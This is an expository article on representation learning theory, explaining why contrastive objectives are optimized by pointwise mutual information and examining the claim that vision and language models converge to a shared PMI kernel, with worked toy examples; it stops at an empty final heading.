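# The pointwise mutual information kernel as the endpoint of representational convergence

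## Pointwise mutual information, similarity kernels and the convergence claim

The platonic representation hypothesis is the conjecture that neural networks trained on different data and with different objectives are coming to represent the world in the same way. Four researchers at MIT proposed it in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024), which surveyed earlier reports of such agreement, added measurements on vision and language models, and argued that the networks are approaching "a shared statistical model of reality". On their account, images and text are both projections of one underlying world, and a network that learns enough from either ends up modeling that world. The name comes from Plato's cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of objects outside. Senior author Phillip Isola said that vision and language models align "because they're both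 shadows of the same world" in Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026).

The 2024 paper gives one exact answer to what a "statistical model of reality" could be. For a certain family of learners in an idealized world, the similarity between two inputs ends up equal to the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of the events behind them, plus a constant. PMI measures how much more often two things occur together than they would by chance. The result is the same for images, words or any other kind of data (any *modality*). Huh and colleagues call this "just one concrete candidate" for the shared representation, and add that other modeling assumptions could lead to other candidates. So the broad hypothesis could be right even if this answer is wrong. The hypothesis could also be wrong even if the derivation is correct, since the derivation concerns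 an idealized world and real networks may not resemble the learners in it.

### Representations and kernels

A representation is a function f that assigns a vector, meaning a list of numbers, to each input, such as a photograph or a sentence. The list typically contains a few hundred or a few thousand numbers, which individually carry little meaning. If the same algorithm trains twice on the same data, the vector for "cat" will usually point in a different direction each time, because each run starts from random values. Ramidi and Scharp (2026) stress in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* that the runs share the way the vector for "cat" relates to all the other vectors.

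The kernel of a representation keeps those relations and drops the rest. For two inputs a and b it is the inner product of their vectors:

K(a, b) = ⟨f(a), f(b)⟩

The inner product of two vectors is the sum of their entry-by-entry products. For n inputs, the kernel is an n-by-n table of these similarities. Applying the same rotation to every vector leaves the table unchanged, so the arbitrary direction of the vector for "cat" doesn't matter. Tables from two networks can also be compared cell by cell even if the networks use vectors of different sizes.

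Comparing a vision model with a language model requires matched inputs, such as pictures and their captions. The vision model's similarity score for pictures of an apple and an orange can then be compared with the language model's score for the words "apple" and "orange". Alignment is the degree to which the two models' kernels agree, and researchers measure it in several ways. Huh and colleagues mainly counted shared neighbors. For each input, they found the k most similar inputs under each kernel and computed the fraction that appeared in both lists.

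The choice of score matters because the PMI claim predicts the entries of the table, up to a constant, and two kernels can agree on which items are neighbors while differing in their entries. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that network size inflates the usual similarity scores. After they corrected for this, vision and language models still agreed on local neighborhoods, but most of the apparent global convergence disappeared, and local distances did not show the same agreement. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) is more favorable to global structure, but reports that convergence weakens as the required match in distances gets stricter. On this evidence, models seem fairly likely to share neighborhoods, but much less likely to share the similarity values that the PMI claim requires.

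### PMI and the density ratio

For two outcomes a and b,

PMI(a, b) = log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b)) ]

The numerator is the probability that a and b occur together, and the denominator is what that probability would be if they were independent. This fraction is the density ratio, and PMI is its logarithm. Independent outcomes have a density ratio of 1 and a PMI of zero. PMI is positive for pairs that occur together more often than they would by chance, negative for pairs that do so less often, and minus infinity for pairs that never occur together.

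The information theorist Robert Fano introduced PMI in 1961 under the name "mutual information", which now refers to the average of PMI over all pairs. Church and Hanks (1990), in *Word Association Norms, Mutual Information, and Lexicography*, used PMI to measure association between words. *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2026) recounts one of their examples, in which the verb "drink" has a high PMI with "coffee" as its object.

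Some real counts show what the denominator does. In a 50-million-word sample of encyclopedia text, "puerto" occurs 1,938 times, "rico" 1,311 times, and the two together 1,159 times. That is about 22,800 times the rate for independent words, a PMI of 10.03 in natural logs. The words "of" and "and" occur together 1,190 times in the same sample, slightly more often than "puerto" and "rico". But each is so common that chance alone would produce tens of thousands of such pairs, and their PMI is −3.71. Raw co-occurrence counts mostly track how frequent the words are, and PMI divides that out. (It arguably overcorrects, since rare words tend to get very high scores.)

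The density ratio can also be read in terms of prediction, since it equals P(a | b) / P(a), the factor by which the presence of b changes the probability of a. *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (van den Oord, Li and Vinyals, 2018) uses it in this form, with a as a future observation and b as a summary of the past. The paper is one of the main ways the ratio entered modern representation learning.

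### Contrastive learning

Contrastive learning trains a representation without labels by teaching a model to tell pairs that belong together from other pairs. A *positive pair* is drawn from a joint distribution over pairs, called the co-occurrence law. A *negative pair* has the same kind of members, drawn independently. A function called the critic scores each pair, here usually by taking the inner product of its two members' vectors. Training adjusts the vectors so that positive pairs score higher than negative ones.

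In InfoNCE, the version that van den Oord and colleagues introduced, the model must pick out the one positive example among N candidates. By Bayes' rule, the best scores for this task equal the log of the density ratio, which is the PMI, plus an offset. The convergence argument uses this result. If the score is an inner product, then the best kernel is also PMI plus an offset.

Whether a logarithm appears depends on the loss, though. *Contrastive Learning Can Find An Optimal Basis For Approximately View-Invariant Functions* (Johnson, El Hanchi and Maddison, 2022) compares three contrastive losses and shows that the density ratio minimizes each of them (up to a factor for InfoNCE). For InfoNCE and a logistic loss, the *exponential* of the inner product matches the ratio, so the inner product matches PMI. For the spectral contrastive loss, the inner product matches the ratio directly, without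 a logarithm. Contrastive learners with different losses can therefore extract the same statistical information and still have different kernels.

The co-occurrence law also depends partly on what people choose to count as a positive pair. The word-embedding method word2vec pairs nearby words, the image learner SimCLR pairs two altered copies of one image, and CLIP pairs an image with its caption. In their idealized world, Huh and colleagues pair observations that are close together in time. They also assume that every event has exactly one observation in each modality, so moving from images to words only relabels the events and leaves every PMI value unchanged. As an example, they write on the paper's website that a text model's similarity for the words "red" and "orange" and a vision model's similarity for a red patch and an orange patch would both equal the PMI of the two color events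 plus a constant.

### A toy world of four events

A very small example makes the quantities concrete. Suppose the world contains four events, numbered 1 to 4, that lie on a ring in that order, so that 4 is next to 1. Each has probability 1/4. Two independent draws then produce any given ordered pair with probability 1/16, or 0.0625. Under *law A*, positive pairs follow these probabilities instead:

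| Pair | P(a, b) | Density ratio | PMI (natural log) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An event with itself | 0.12 | 1.92 | 0.652 |
| An event with one of its neighbors | 0.05 | 0.80 | −0.223 |
| An event with the opposite event | 0.03 | 0.48 | −0.734 |

Each event has one pairing with itself, two with neighbors and one with its opposite, so its marginal probability is 0.12 + 0.05 + 0.05 + 0.03 = 0.25. The density ratio divides each joint probability by 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625. Even neighbors have a negative PMI. They occur together less often than they would by chance, because events' pairings with themselves take up nearly half of the total probability. The geometry depends only on neighbors having a higher PMI than opposites.

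The full PMI table is:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **1** | 0.652 | −0.223 | −0.734 | −0.223 |
| **2** | −0.223 | 0.652 | −0.223 | −0.734 |
| **3** | −0.734 | −0.223 | 0.652 | −0.223 |
| **4** | −0.223 | −0.734 | −0.223 | 0.652 |

Each row is the row above it shifted one place to the right, with the last entry wrapping around to the front. Someone with only this table could recover the ring without being told that the events formed one. Four labeled events can be arranged on a ring in three ways, depending on which event is opposite event 1. The lowest entry in the first row is for event 3, so event 3 is opposite event 1. The table doesn't determine where the ring starts or which direction it runs.

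A kernel also determines the distances between vectors. The squared distance between two vectors is K(a, a) + K(b, b) − 2K(a, b). A constant added to every entry cancels out, so the offset in the PMI claim does not change the distances. If a representation has these PMI values plus a suitable constant as its kernel, neighbors lie 1.32 apart and opposites 1.67 apart. A flat square with sides of 1.32 would have diagonals of 1.87, so the four points form a slightly buckled square, with one pair of opposite corners raised and the other pair lowered.

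Real language also contains such rings. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, found that how often two month names occur together in text depends approximately only on the interval between the months. The table for the months therefore has the same shifted-row pattern as the toy table, with twelve rows instead of four. They proved that word embeddings learned from such statistics place the months on a closed loop, and they found the loop both in embeddings from Wikipedia text and inside large language models. Their matrix is closely related to PMI. Each entry is the difference between P(a, b) and P(a)P(b), divided by the average of the two. In the toy world it gives 0.630, −0.222 and −0.703, against PMI values of 0.652, −0.223 and −0.734. The loop remained when they deleted every sentence that mentioned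 two months together. They attribute this to the many other words whose use varies with the season, so the geometry of the twelve months can depend on much more than how often the months occur with one another.

### Where the disagreement lies

Researchers broadly accept that co-occurrence statistics shape what these learners represent. They disagree about which function of those statistics the representations converge to, and about whether reaching it is what makes a representation good.

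Huh and colleagues propose the pointwise mutual information (PMI) kernel as the endpoint of representational convergence. Later theoretical work often repeats the identity behind their proposal. For example, *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) states it for a fully unconstrained model and treats convergence to the PMI table as one possible cause of alignment.

A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) brings the vectors of two related inputs together, while a second term in its loss stops all vectors from collapsing to a single point. In *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, Balestriero and LeCun (2026) prove that when this second term forces the coordinates to be uncorrelated and of equal variance, the learner recovers the leading eigenvectors of a normalized co-occurrence matrix, which are patterns over events that the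 matrix only rescales. Two such learners with the same co-occurrence law agree up to a rotation if there is a gap between the eigenvalues they keep and those they drop. This account involves no logarithm. With two dimensions and law A, it puts the four events at the corners of a flat square, whereas PMI gives a buckled one. Both shapes are rings, so a ring inside a trained network is poor evidence for either account over the other.

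Li (2026) objects in *Same-State Pairs Make One JEPA Proof of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis Vacuous* that the gap can vanish. If both members of every positive pair show the same state of the world, the toy table would hold 0.25 for each event paired with itself and zero everywhere else. The table would not distinguish neighbors from opposites, and the learner would have no unique endpoint unless it kept every dimension. The PMI account also has a problem with that table, since the log of zero is minus infinity.

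The remaining objection is that the endpoint may not matter. Bizeul, Schölkopf and Allen (2024), in *A Probabilistic Model behind Self-Supervised Learning*, accept that InfoNCE reaches its optimum when similarity equals PMI plus a constant. But they deny that mutual information is the underlying reason such learning works, and argue instead that it works because it clusters inputs with the same content. Part of their evidence is that practitioners often get better representations from cosine similarity, which is bounded between −1 and 1, than from an unrestricted inner product. PMI has no lower limit, so cosine similarity is less able to match it. If Bizeul and colleagues are right, a network can become very capable without its kernel coming close to the PMI table, and better performance alone would be no reason to expect convergence to that table.

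## Why contrastive objectives are minimized by a log density ratio

A contrastive learner's best possible scores equal PMI plus an offset. This is because the critic solves a classification problem under a contrastive loss, and its best possible scores must produce the answer given by Bayes' rule. Depending on the loss and the number of encoders, the offset can be a known number, an unknown constant, or a different value for every input. If it varies with the input, the scores do not form a kernel.

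### Telling positive pairs from negative ones

Noise-contrastive estimation (NCE) began as a method for fitting probability models. Many models give each data point a number that is only proportional to its probability, and finding the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one can take a great deal of computation. Gutmann and Hyvärinen (2010), in *Noise-contrastive estimation*, avoided that computation by training a classifier to tell real data from artificial noise. The classifier learns the log of the ratio of the data density to the noise density, and multiplying the ratio by the known noise density gives the data density. Contrastive learning needs only the ratio, which is P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b)) because positive pairs serve as the data and negative pairs as the noise.

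Suppose that each training pair is positive with probability p_pos and negative otherwise. The critic gives the pair a score g(a, b), and the logistic function σ(g) = 1 / (1 + e^(−g)) turns the score into a probability that the pair is positive. The binary NCE loss is

L = p_pos · E_pos[−log σ(g(a, b))] + (1 − p_pos) · E_neg[−log(1 − σ(g(a, b)))]

where E_pos and E_neg are averages over positive and negative pairs. If the critic can take any value on any pair, the loss splits into a separate problem for each pair. Writing s for σ(g(a, b)), the pair (a, b) contributes

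−p_pos P(a, b) log s − (1 − p_pos) P(a) P(b) log(1 − s)

The derivative with respect to s is zero at

s = p_pos P(a, b) / [p_pos P(a, b) + (1 − p_pos) P(a) P(b)]

This is Bayes' rule for the probability that the pair is positive. To recover the score, invert the logistic function, which means taking the log odds, log(s / (1 − s)):

g*(a, b) = PMI(a, b) + log[p_pos / (1 − p_pos)]

The logarithm in PMI therefore comes from the logistic function. The offset depends only on the ratio of positives to negatives, so it is the same for every pair. It is zero when positives and negatives are equally common.

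Events 1 and 2 of the toy world are neighbors under law A. A positive draw produces this pair with probability 0.05, and a negative draw with probability 0.0625. If half of the training pairs are positive, the best classifier gives the pair a 0.05 / 0.1125 = 44.4% chance of being positive. The log odds are log 0.8 = −0.223, which is the pair's PMI. With four negatives for every positive, the chance falls to 16.7% and the log odds to −1.609. Subtracting the offset, log(0.2 / 0.8) = −1.386, gives −0.223 again.

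In the longer journal version, *Noise-Contrastive Estimation of Unnormalized Statistical Models, with Applications to Natural Image Statistics*, Gutmann and Hyvärinen (2012) prove that this optimum is unique if the noise covers every point where data can occur. Contrastive learning meets this condition automatically. If a and b can occur together, each has nonzero marginal probability, so drawing them independently can also produce the pair.

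### Picking the positive from a set

In InfoNCE, the model must instead pick the positive for one input a, called the anchor, out of N candidates x_1, …, x_N. The positive comes from P(x | a) and the others from P(x). If every position is equally likely in advance, Bayes' rule gives

P(i is the positive) = P(x_i | a) ∏_{l≠i} P(x_l) / Σ_j [P(x_j | a) ∏_{l≠j} P(x_l)]

Dividing top and bottom by the product of all the P(x_l) leaves

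P(i is the positive) = r(a, x_i) / Σ_j r(a, x_j)

where r is the density ratio. The model's own answer has the same form, with e^(g(a, x_i)) in place of r(a, x_i). The two agree for every set of candidates only if the difference between any two scores, g(a, x_i) − g(a, x_j), equals the difference between the two PMI values. The best critic is therefore

g*(a, b) = PMI(a, b) + c(a)

for some function c of the anchor. As van den Oord and colleagues point out, the number of negatives does not affect the result.

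Now let event 1 be the anchor and events 2, 3 and 1 the candidates. (A candidate can be the same event as the anchor.) Their density ratios are 0.80, 0.48 and 1.92, which sum to 3.20, so the best probabilities are 25%, 15% and 60%. Scores of −0.223, −0.734 and 0.652 give these probabilities, and adding 5 to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged.

These probabilities are a poor substitute for the scores. If event 4 joins the candidates, the sum rises to 4.00 and event 2's probability drops from 25% to 20%, although its PMI with the anchor has not changed. Woodrow and Piech (2026) ran into this problem in *PromptNCE* when they asked language models to estimate PMI by dividing probability among listed options. The log of such a probability is PMI minus a term that depends on the whole list, so it can be used to rank options within one list but not to compare options from different lists.

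### What fixes the offset

The offset c(a) is arbitrary because InfoNCE only compares candidates that share an anchor. Adding c(a) to all their scores multiplies the numerator and denominator by the same factor, which leaves the loss unchanged. Binary NCE classifies each pair separately, so it fixes the offset.

A free offset can make comparisons between anchors wrong. Suppose c(1) = 0 and c(3) = 1. For anchor 1, the neighboring event 2 has a score of −0.223, while for anchor 3, the opposite event 1 has a score of −0.734 + 1 = 0.266. The opposite pair now scores higher than the neighboring pair, even though the candidates for each anchor are still ranked correctly.

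A single shared encoder removes this freedom. If both members of a pair pass through the same function f, the optimum requires

⟨f(a), f(b)⟩ = PMI(a, b) + c(a)

⟨f(b), f(a)⟩ = PMI(b, a) + c(b)

The left sides are equal because the order of the vectors does not affect an inner product. PMI(a, b) and PMI(b, a) are also equal if the co-occurrence law is symmetric. The law that Huh and colleagues use is symmetric, since it counts two observations within a time window in either order. So c(a) = c(b) for every pair with a finite PMI, and in their setting the offset is one constant. (The argument presupposes that inner products can reach the optimum at all, which is a separate question.)

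With two separate encoders, the loss again doesn't determine the offset. If scores have the form ⟨f(a), h(b)⟩, one can append c(a) to f(a) and 1 to h(b). Every score for anchor a then rises by c(a), and the loss doesn't change. The original method of van den Oord and colleagues uses separate encoders, one to summarize the past and another to encode the future.

CLIP also has two encoders, one for images and one for captions, but it uses a symmetric loss. Half of the loss trains the model to pick the right caption y for an image x, and the other half trains it to pick the right image for a caption. The first half is minimized only by scores of the form PMI(x, y) + c(x), and the second only by scores of the form PMI(x, y) + d(y). PMI plus a constant minimizes both halves at once, so any minimizer of the total must also minimize both. Then c(x) = d(y) for every image and caption, so the score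 is again PMI plus a constant. *Weighted Point Set Embedding for Multimodal Contrastive Learning Toward Optimal Similarity Metric* (Uesaka, Suzuki and colleagues, 2024) starts from this optimum.

However, the symmetric loss constrains only the scores between images and captions. If we multiplied the first coordinate of every image vector by ten and divided the first coordinate of every caption vector by ten, the image–caption scores would stay the same, but the similarities among the images would change. CLIP restricts this freedom by giving every vector a length of 1. Even so, the derivation alone doesn't determine the image–image kernel that the convergence claim is about.

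Changing the task can also fix the offset. *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation* (Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues, 2025) adds one more possible answer to InfoNCE, that none of the candidates is the positive. In the toy example, if this answer is as likely in advance as any single candidate, the best probabilities are 1 / 4.2 = 23.8% for "none" and 0.8 / 4.2 = 19.0% for event 2. Dividing the second by the first gives the density ratio, 0.8, with no unknown factor. With a single candidate, the method reduces to binary NCE.

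The added answer did not produce better representations. Ryu and colleagues trained an image network on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 categories, and fitted a linear classifier to its vectors. Accuracy was 65.98% with ordinary InfoNCE and 65.74% with the added answer. They suggest that the offset is either nearly constant in practice or irrelevant to representation quality. The result is not surprising if both views of an image pass through one network, as in SimCLR, because the symmetry argument then implies a nearly constant offset.

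### Temperature

In practice the score is usually the inner product divided by a positive temperature τ. At the optimum the score still equals PMI plus an offset, so the inner product equals τ times that sum. In the toy world, an event's PMI with itself and its PMI with the opposite event differ by 1.386. At τ = 0.1 the corresponding inner products differ by only 0.139, and all distances shrink to √0.1, or about 0.32, of their values at τ = 1.

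This rescaling does not weaken the convergence claim. Two models with different temperatures would have kernels that differ in scale and offset but give each input the same neighbors. Centered kernel alignment, a common score for comparing whole kernels, is also unaffected by overall scale.

Temperature matters when every vector has length 1. The inner product then lies between −1 and 1, so dividing it by the temperature τ gives a score between −1/τ and 1/τ. The word pairs "puerto"–"rico" and "of"–"and" have PMI values of 10.03 and −3.71. To fit both, the scores need a range of at least 13.74, which requires a temperature below about 0.146. CLIP learns its temperature during training, and typical implementations keep 1/τ between 1 and 100, so this condition is easy to meet. Meeting it is not enough, because the vectors must also match all the other entries of the table.

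### The loss value, the critic and the encoder

Discussions of InfoNCE often confuse the value of the loss, the critic that minimizes it and the encoder inside that critic. Van den Oord and colleagues showed that log N minus the loss, where N is the number of candidates, is a lower bound on mutual information, the average PMI over positive pairs. The bound can be loose. When the true mutual information is 2 bits for every anchor, the estimate cannot exceed about 1.19 bits with 4 candidates or 1.93 bits with 64. Ryu and colleagues prove that the value of the loss estimates a generalized Jensen–Shannon divergence instead, although the bound led many researchers to see contrastive training as a way of maximizing or measuring mutual information.

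A poor estimate of mutual information is not evidence that a model has failed to learn PMI. Under law A, the mutual information is 0.136 nats. With only two candidates, the lowest achievable loss is 0.629, so the estimate is log 2 − 0.629 = 0.064, less than half the true value. The critic that achieves this loss still equals PMI plus an offset on every pair.

The PMI result applies to the score and constrains the encoder's vectors less directly. In the method of van den Oord and colleagues, the score is z^T W c, where z and c are the vectors from the two networks and W is a learned matrix, so the plain inner product of z and c could be quite different from PMI. Researchers also often take their vectors from an earlier layer than the one that enters the loss. Uesaka and colleagues tested both layers of a CLIP model that they trained on about 12 million image–caption pairs. Linear classifiers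 averaged 77.89% across 13 benchmarks with the vectors from the loss, to which the PMI result applies, and 81.03% with those from just before the final projection.

### What an optimal critic guarantees

Uesaka and colleagues prove that, under some conditions, a critic equal to PMI plus a constant makes classification easy. To sort images into K classes, they choose a set Y_i of captions for each class i, such as "a photo of a dog" and "an example of a dog". They then build a linear classifier on the image vectors. Its weight vector for class i is the average of the caption vectors in Y_i, divided by τ, and its bias is log P(Y_i). People already use CLIP in a similar way to classify images without further training.

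For an image x, the score of class i is the average of PMI(x, y) over the captions in Y_i, plus log P(Y_i). Up to a constant, this rearranges to

score_i(x) = log P(Y_i | x) − KL( p(y | Y_i) ‖ p(y | x, Y_i) )

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The score is therefore the log probability that the image's caption belongs to the set, minus a penalty if the image also affects the relative probabilities of captions within the set.

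The theorem bounds the excess risk, which is the gap in average cross-entropy loss between this linear classifier and the best possible classifier. The bound is the sum of two average divergences. One measures how far the true class probabilities are from the probabilities of the caption sets, and the other is the penalty in the formula above. Uesaka and colleagues argue that both should be small for template captions, which name the class and mention little else about the image.

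We can check the theorem's bound in the toy world. Suppose the task is to predict, from one member of a positive pair, whether the other is in {1, 2} or {3, 4}. For event 1, the true probability of {1, 2} is (0.12 + 0.05) / 0.25 = 0.68. The average PMI of event 1 is 0.215 with {1, 2} and −0.479 with {3, 4}. The biases are equal and the averages differ by 0.693, which is log 2, so the classifier gives {1, 2} a probability of 2/3. The excess risk is only about 0.0004, compared with a bound of 0.073, so the bound can be very loose.

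A companion lemma shows that if every score is within Δ of its optimal value, the classifier's loss exceeds the minimum by at most 2Δ. But Δ is the largest error over all pairs, so a single pair that never occurs together makes Δ infinite and the bound useless. The converse also fails, since a model whose scores are far from PMI may still classify well.

Experimental support for the theorem is modest. Uesaka and colleagues replaced CLIP's single vectors with weighted sets of vectors, which can approximate PMI more closely. Average linear-classification accuracy rose from 67.00% to 69.01% on a smaller training set and from 77.89% to 79.08% on a larger one. This fits the theorem, though a more flexible similarity might help for other reasons. An earlier speech experiment by van den Oord and colleagues gives less support. A linear classifier identified speech sounds from their model's vectors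 with 64.6% accuracy, and adding one hidden layer raised this to 72.5%. If training had reached the optimum and the theorem's conditions had held, the linear classifier should have been close to the best possible, so at least one of these assumptions probably failed.

### The idealizations behind the derivation

The derivation assumes unlimited data, a critic that can assign any value to any pair, and an optimizer that finds the global minimum, none of which is available in real training.

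With limited data, the number of negatives affects the accuracy of the estimate, even though it does not change the optimum. Gutmann and Hyvärinen calculated the effect for ordinary normalized models when the noise has the same distribution as the data. With one noise sample per data point, the variance of the estimate is twice the theoretical minimum, and with ten it is 1.1 times the minimum. This may partly explain why binary NCE reached only 61.69% in the CIFAR-100 experiment, about four points below InfoNCE, which used 255 negatives per anchor.

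A network with finitely many parameters also restricts the available critics, and can create local optima that the idealized problem doesn't have. Ryu and colleagues tested another loss, based on the spherical score, for which the density ratio is again the unique optimum. The model trained with it reached 4.33% accuracy, where random guessing gives 1%. They attribute this to poor optimization. Training can therefore end far from a loss's minimum.

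The negatives must also be independent of the anchor. If a speech model draws its negatives only from the anchor's own speaker, the denominator becomes the probability of a sound for that speaker, and the optimum is PMI within a speaker. When van den Oord and colleagues varied the negatives, their model classified speech sounds with 64.6% accuracy using negatives from all speakers, 65.5% using negatives from the same speaker, and 57.3% using negatives from all speakers but excluding the current recording.

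Finally, a critic's loss can be nearly optimal even when its scores are not. Suppose a positive has a PMI of 10 with its anchor, and 63 negatives each have a PMI of zero. The optimal critic gives the positive a probability of 99.7%. A critic that scores the positive 8 instead of 10 gives it 97.9%, and the loss on that example rises by only 0.018, so training does little to correct the error. Yet an error of 2 in a single score makes the lemma's bound at least 4, which is too loose to be useful for most purposes.

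In *Generative Representation Learning for Scalable Latent Tokenization*, Baade, Sargent and colleagues (2026) raise a related complaint, that a few bits of information can be enough to satisfy a contrastive objective. Their alternative, which does not rely on negatives, uses a generative model to estimate the PMI between two masked views of an image, log P(y | x) − log P(y). A second network then learns vectors whose inner products match that estimate. In practice, the inner products match a weighted version of PMI, because fine pixel detail would otherwise dominate. The loss is the squared error, so it penalizes an error of 2 equally whether the PMI is 10 or zero.

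## The argument that every modality leads to the same kernel

An optimal contrastive learner recovers the PMI of its own inputs. An image learner recovers how often images occur together, and a text learner recovers how often words do, but the derivation doesn't guarantee that the two sets of statistics agree. To connect them, Huh and colleagues describe an idealized world in which images and words are two ways of recording the same events.

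### The argument in six steps

1. An unknown distribution P(Z) generates the world, which is a sequence of discrete events z_1, …, z_T.

2. Each modality records the events through an observation function. The function is deterministic, so the same event always gives the same observation, and bijective, so different events always give different observations. The observations can be pixels, sounds, masses, torques, words or anything else.

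3. Two observations co-occur if they fall within a time window of each other. Writing X_t for the observation at time t,

   P_coor(x_a, x_b) ∝ Σ P(X_t = x_a, X_t′ = x_b), summed over all t and t′ with |t − t′| ≤ T_window

   Positive pairs follow this law. The members of a negative pair come independently from any point in time.

4. A contrastive learner trains on these pairs until its kernel equals PMI plus a constant: ⟨f_X(x_a), f_X(x_b)⟩ = PMI(x_a, x_b) + c_X. (This requires a world smooth enough for inner products to take those values.)

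5. Because the observation function is a bijection, X_t = x_a exactly when Z_t = z_a. The two statements have the same probability, so PMI(x_a, x_b) = PMI(z_a, z_b).

6. The same reasoning applies to a second modality Y, so

   ⟨f_X(x_a), f_X(x_b)⟩ − c_X = PMI(z_a, z_b) = ⟨f_Y(y_a), f_Y(y_b)⟩ − c_Y

Moving from observations to events in step 5 only changes the names. This is simple because the variables are discrete, whereas a bijection between continuous variables can stretch or squeeze probability densities. The stretching factors would cancel in the density ratio, though, so PMI would stay the same even where the co-occurrence probabilities changed.

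The agreement between modalities doesn't really depend on PMI, which supplies a formula for the kernel they share. Balestriero and LeCun prove for JEPAs that an observation function which keeps events distinct only changes the coordinates of the training problem. Two modalities with the same positive pairs therefore have the same training problem, and if that problem has a unique best kernel, both learners reach it. The reasoning carries over to contrastive learners. The modalities would still agree if inner products did not match PMI exactly, provided each encoder can compute any function of its input. Huh and colleagues also note that exact representation is not necessary for convergence.

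### Two modalities for the toy world

The ring of four events needs a history before a time window can apply to it. Suppose that at each step the world stays at its current event with probability 0.22, moves to each neighbor with probability 0.30, and jumps to the opposite event with probability 0.18. Let the window be one step. Each moment then pairs with itself, the moment before and the moment after, because the sum in step 3 includes t = t′. Over a long history, the co-occurrence probabilities are:

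- an event with itself: 1/4 × (1/3 + 2/3 × 0.22) = 0.12
- an event with a given neighbor: 1/4 × 2/3 × 0.30 = 0.05
- an event with its opposite: 1/4 × 2/3 × 0.18 = 0.03

This is law A, and it depends heavily on the pairs with t = t′. Without them, an event would pair with itself with probability 0.055, less than the 0.075 for a neighbor. With a window of zero, they would be the only pairs, and Li showed that a JEPA has no unique endpoint in that case.

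Two modalities record this world. The first shows events 1 to 4 as pictures of a star, a cross, a leaf and a moon, and the second records them as weights of 70, 5, 900 and 31 grams. One learner sees only the pictures, and another sees only the weights. For the history 1, 2, 2, 3, the first learner sees star, cross, cross, leaf, and the second sees 70, 5, 5, 900.

Both learners use binary NCE. The picture learner trains on two positives for every negative, which gives an offset of log 2 = 0.693, and the weight learner on three, which gives log 3 = 1.099. Their optimal kernels are:

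| Events | Pictures | Weights | PMI | Picture kernel | Weight kernel |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 and 1 (same) | star, star | 70 g, 70 g | 0.652 | 1.345 | 1.751 |
| 1 and 2 (neighbors) | star, cross | 70 g, 5 g | −0.223 | 0.470 | 0.875 |
| 2 and 4 (opposites) | cross, moon | 5 g, 31 g | −0.734 | −0.041 | 0.365 |

Every entry in the last column is 0.405 higher than the one beside it, up to rounding. The difference is log 3 − log 2, which comes from the training recipes, not from the world. This constant offset doesn't affect the distances between vectors, so they are the same in both modalities.

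The weights of 5 and 31 grams are the closest two in value, but they have the lowest similarity in the table because they record opposite events. An ideal learner ignores how alike its inputs are and uses only how often they occur together. Real networks tend to give similar inputs similar vectors, so a real weight learner might well have more trouble learning this world than the picture learner does.

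### What the shared kernel leaves out

Huh and colleagues say that the kernel represents "certain pairwise statistics" of P(Z). These statistics don't include the order in which two events occur. If the world moved clockwise around the ring with probability 0.60 and never counterclockwise, with the other probabilities unchanged, event 2 would follow event 1 with probability 0.60 instead of 0.30. But the window counts pairs in either order, so this world would also produce law A and have the same kernel, and a learner that had only the kernel could not distinguish the two worlds.

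Patterns that involve three or more events can also disappear from the PMI table. For example, if every third result in a sequence of coin tosses is heads exactly when the previous two differ, any two results are still independent. The table is therefore the same as for ordinary fair tosses, whatever the window, even though someone who knew the rule could predict a third of the results with certainty.

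So the kernel falls well short of a causal model. Because it is symmetric, it doesn't record which of two events came first. In MIT EECS's *Understanding the nuances of human-like intelligence*, Isola speaks of inferring "some kind of causal reality" from language, images and sound. Large networks may be able to do this, but the PMI argument gives no reason to expect it.

The kernel also doesn't determine which event is which. Someone who had both toy kernels, but did not know which picture went with which weight, would find that 8 of the 24 possible matchings fit perfectly, since the ring can start at any of four places and run in either direction. In *More Data Cannot Break a Symmetry*, Xu and Kanan (2026) prove the general result that similarities alone can identify a correspondence only up to the relabelings that leave every similarity unchanged, regardless of sample size or search method.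 In their simulation of a nine-point ring, 64 times as much search barely improved the matching, while nine irregular points were matched correctly at every level of search. They also split each of 93 representations from vision models in half and tried to match the halves. Changing which nine colors were shown to the models cut the rate of catastrophic mismatches from 75% to 2%.

Perfect symmetry is rare, however. Syrota, Lopez I Serrano and colleagues (2026), in *Identifiable alignment of unpaired representations*, study two models of the same continuous data, with a distance that both models share. They prove that the correspondence is identifiable if and only if the data distribution breaks every symmetry of the underlying space, and that an arbitrarily small change to the distribution is enough to break them all. Real events are presumably less regular than a ring of four, so a shared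 kernel may often determine which picture goes with which word. The match still has to be found, and even 20 items have about 2.4 × 10^18 possible matchings. *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data* (2025) treats the search as a quadratic assignment problem, in which the goal is to find the ordering of one table that best fits the other, and solves it approximately.

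Finally, the kernel determines the vectors only up to rotation or reflection, and also a shift if the offsets differ. In the toy world, the center of the four picture vectors lies 0.75 from the origin and that of the weight vectors 0.98, although the two figures have the same shape. Vectors from two models with the same kernel therefore aren't interchangeable until the rotation is fixed, which matched pairs can do. Balestriero and LeCun prove that k pairs in general position determine the rotation between two k-dimensional embeddings in their setting. Li adds that if the pairs span one dimension fewer, a single reflection remains undetermined. *Canonicalizing Multimodal Contrastive Representation Learning* (2026) applies similar reasoning to image–text models such as CLIP. Models trained on different distributions can share a kernel up to a constant, and if they also agree on a small set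 of anchor items, the map between their unit-length vectors must preserve distances.

### Why the idealized world might resemble practice

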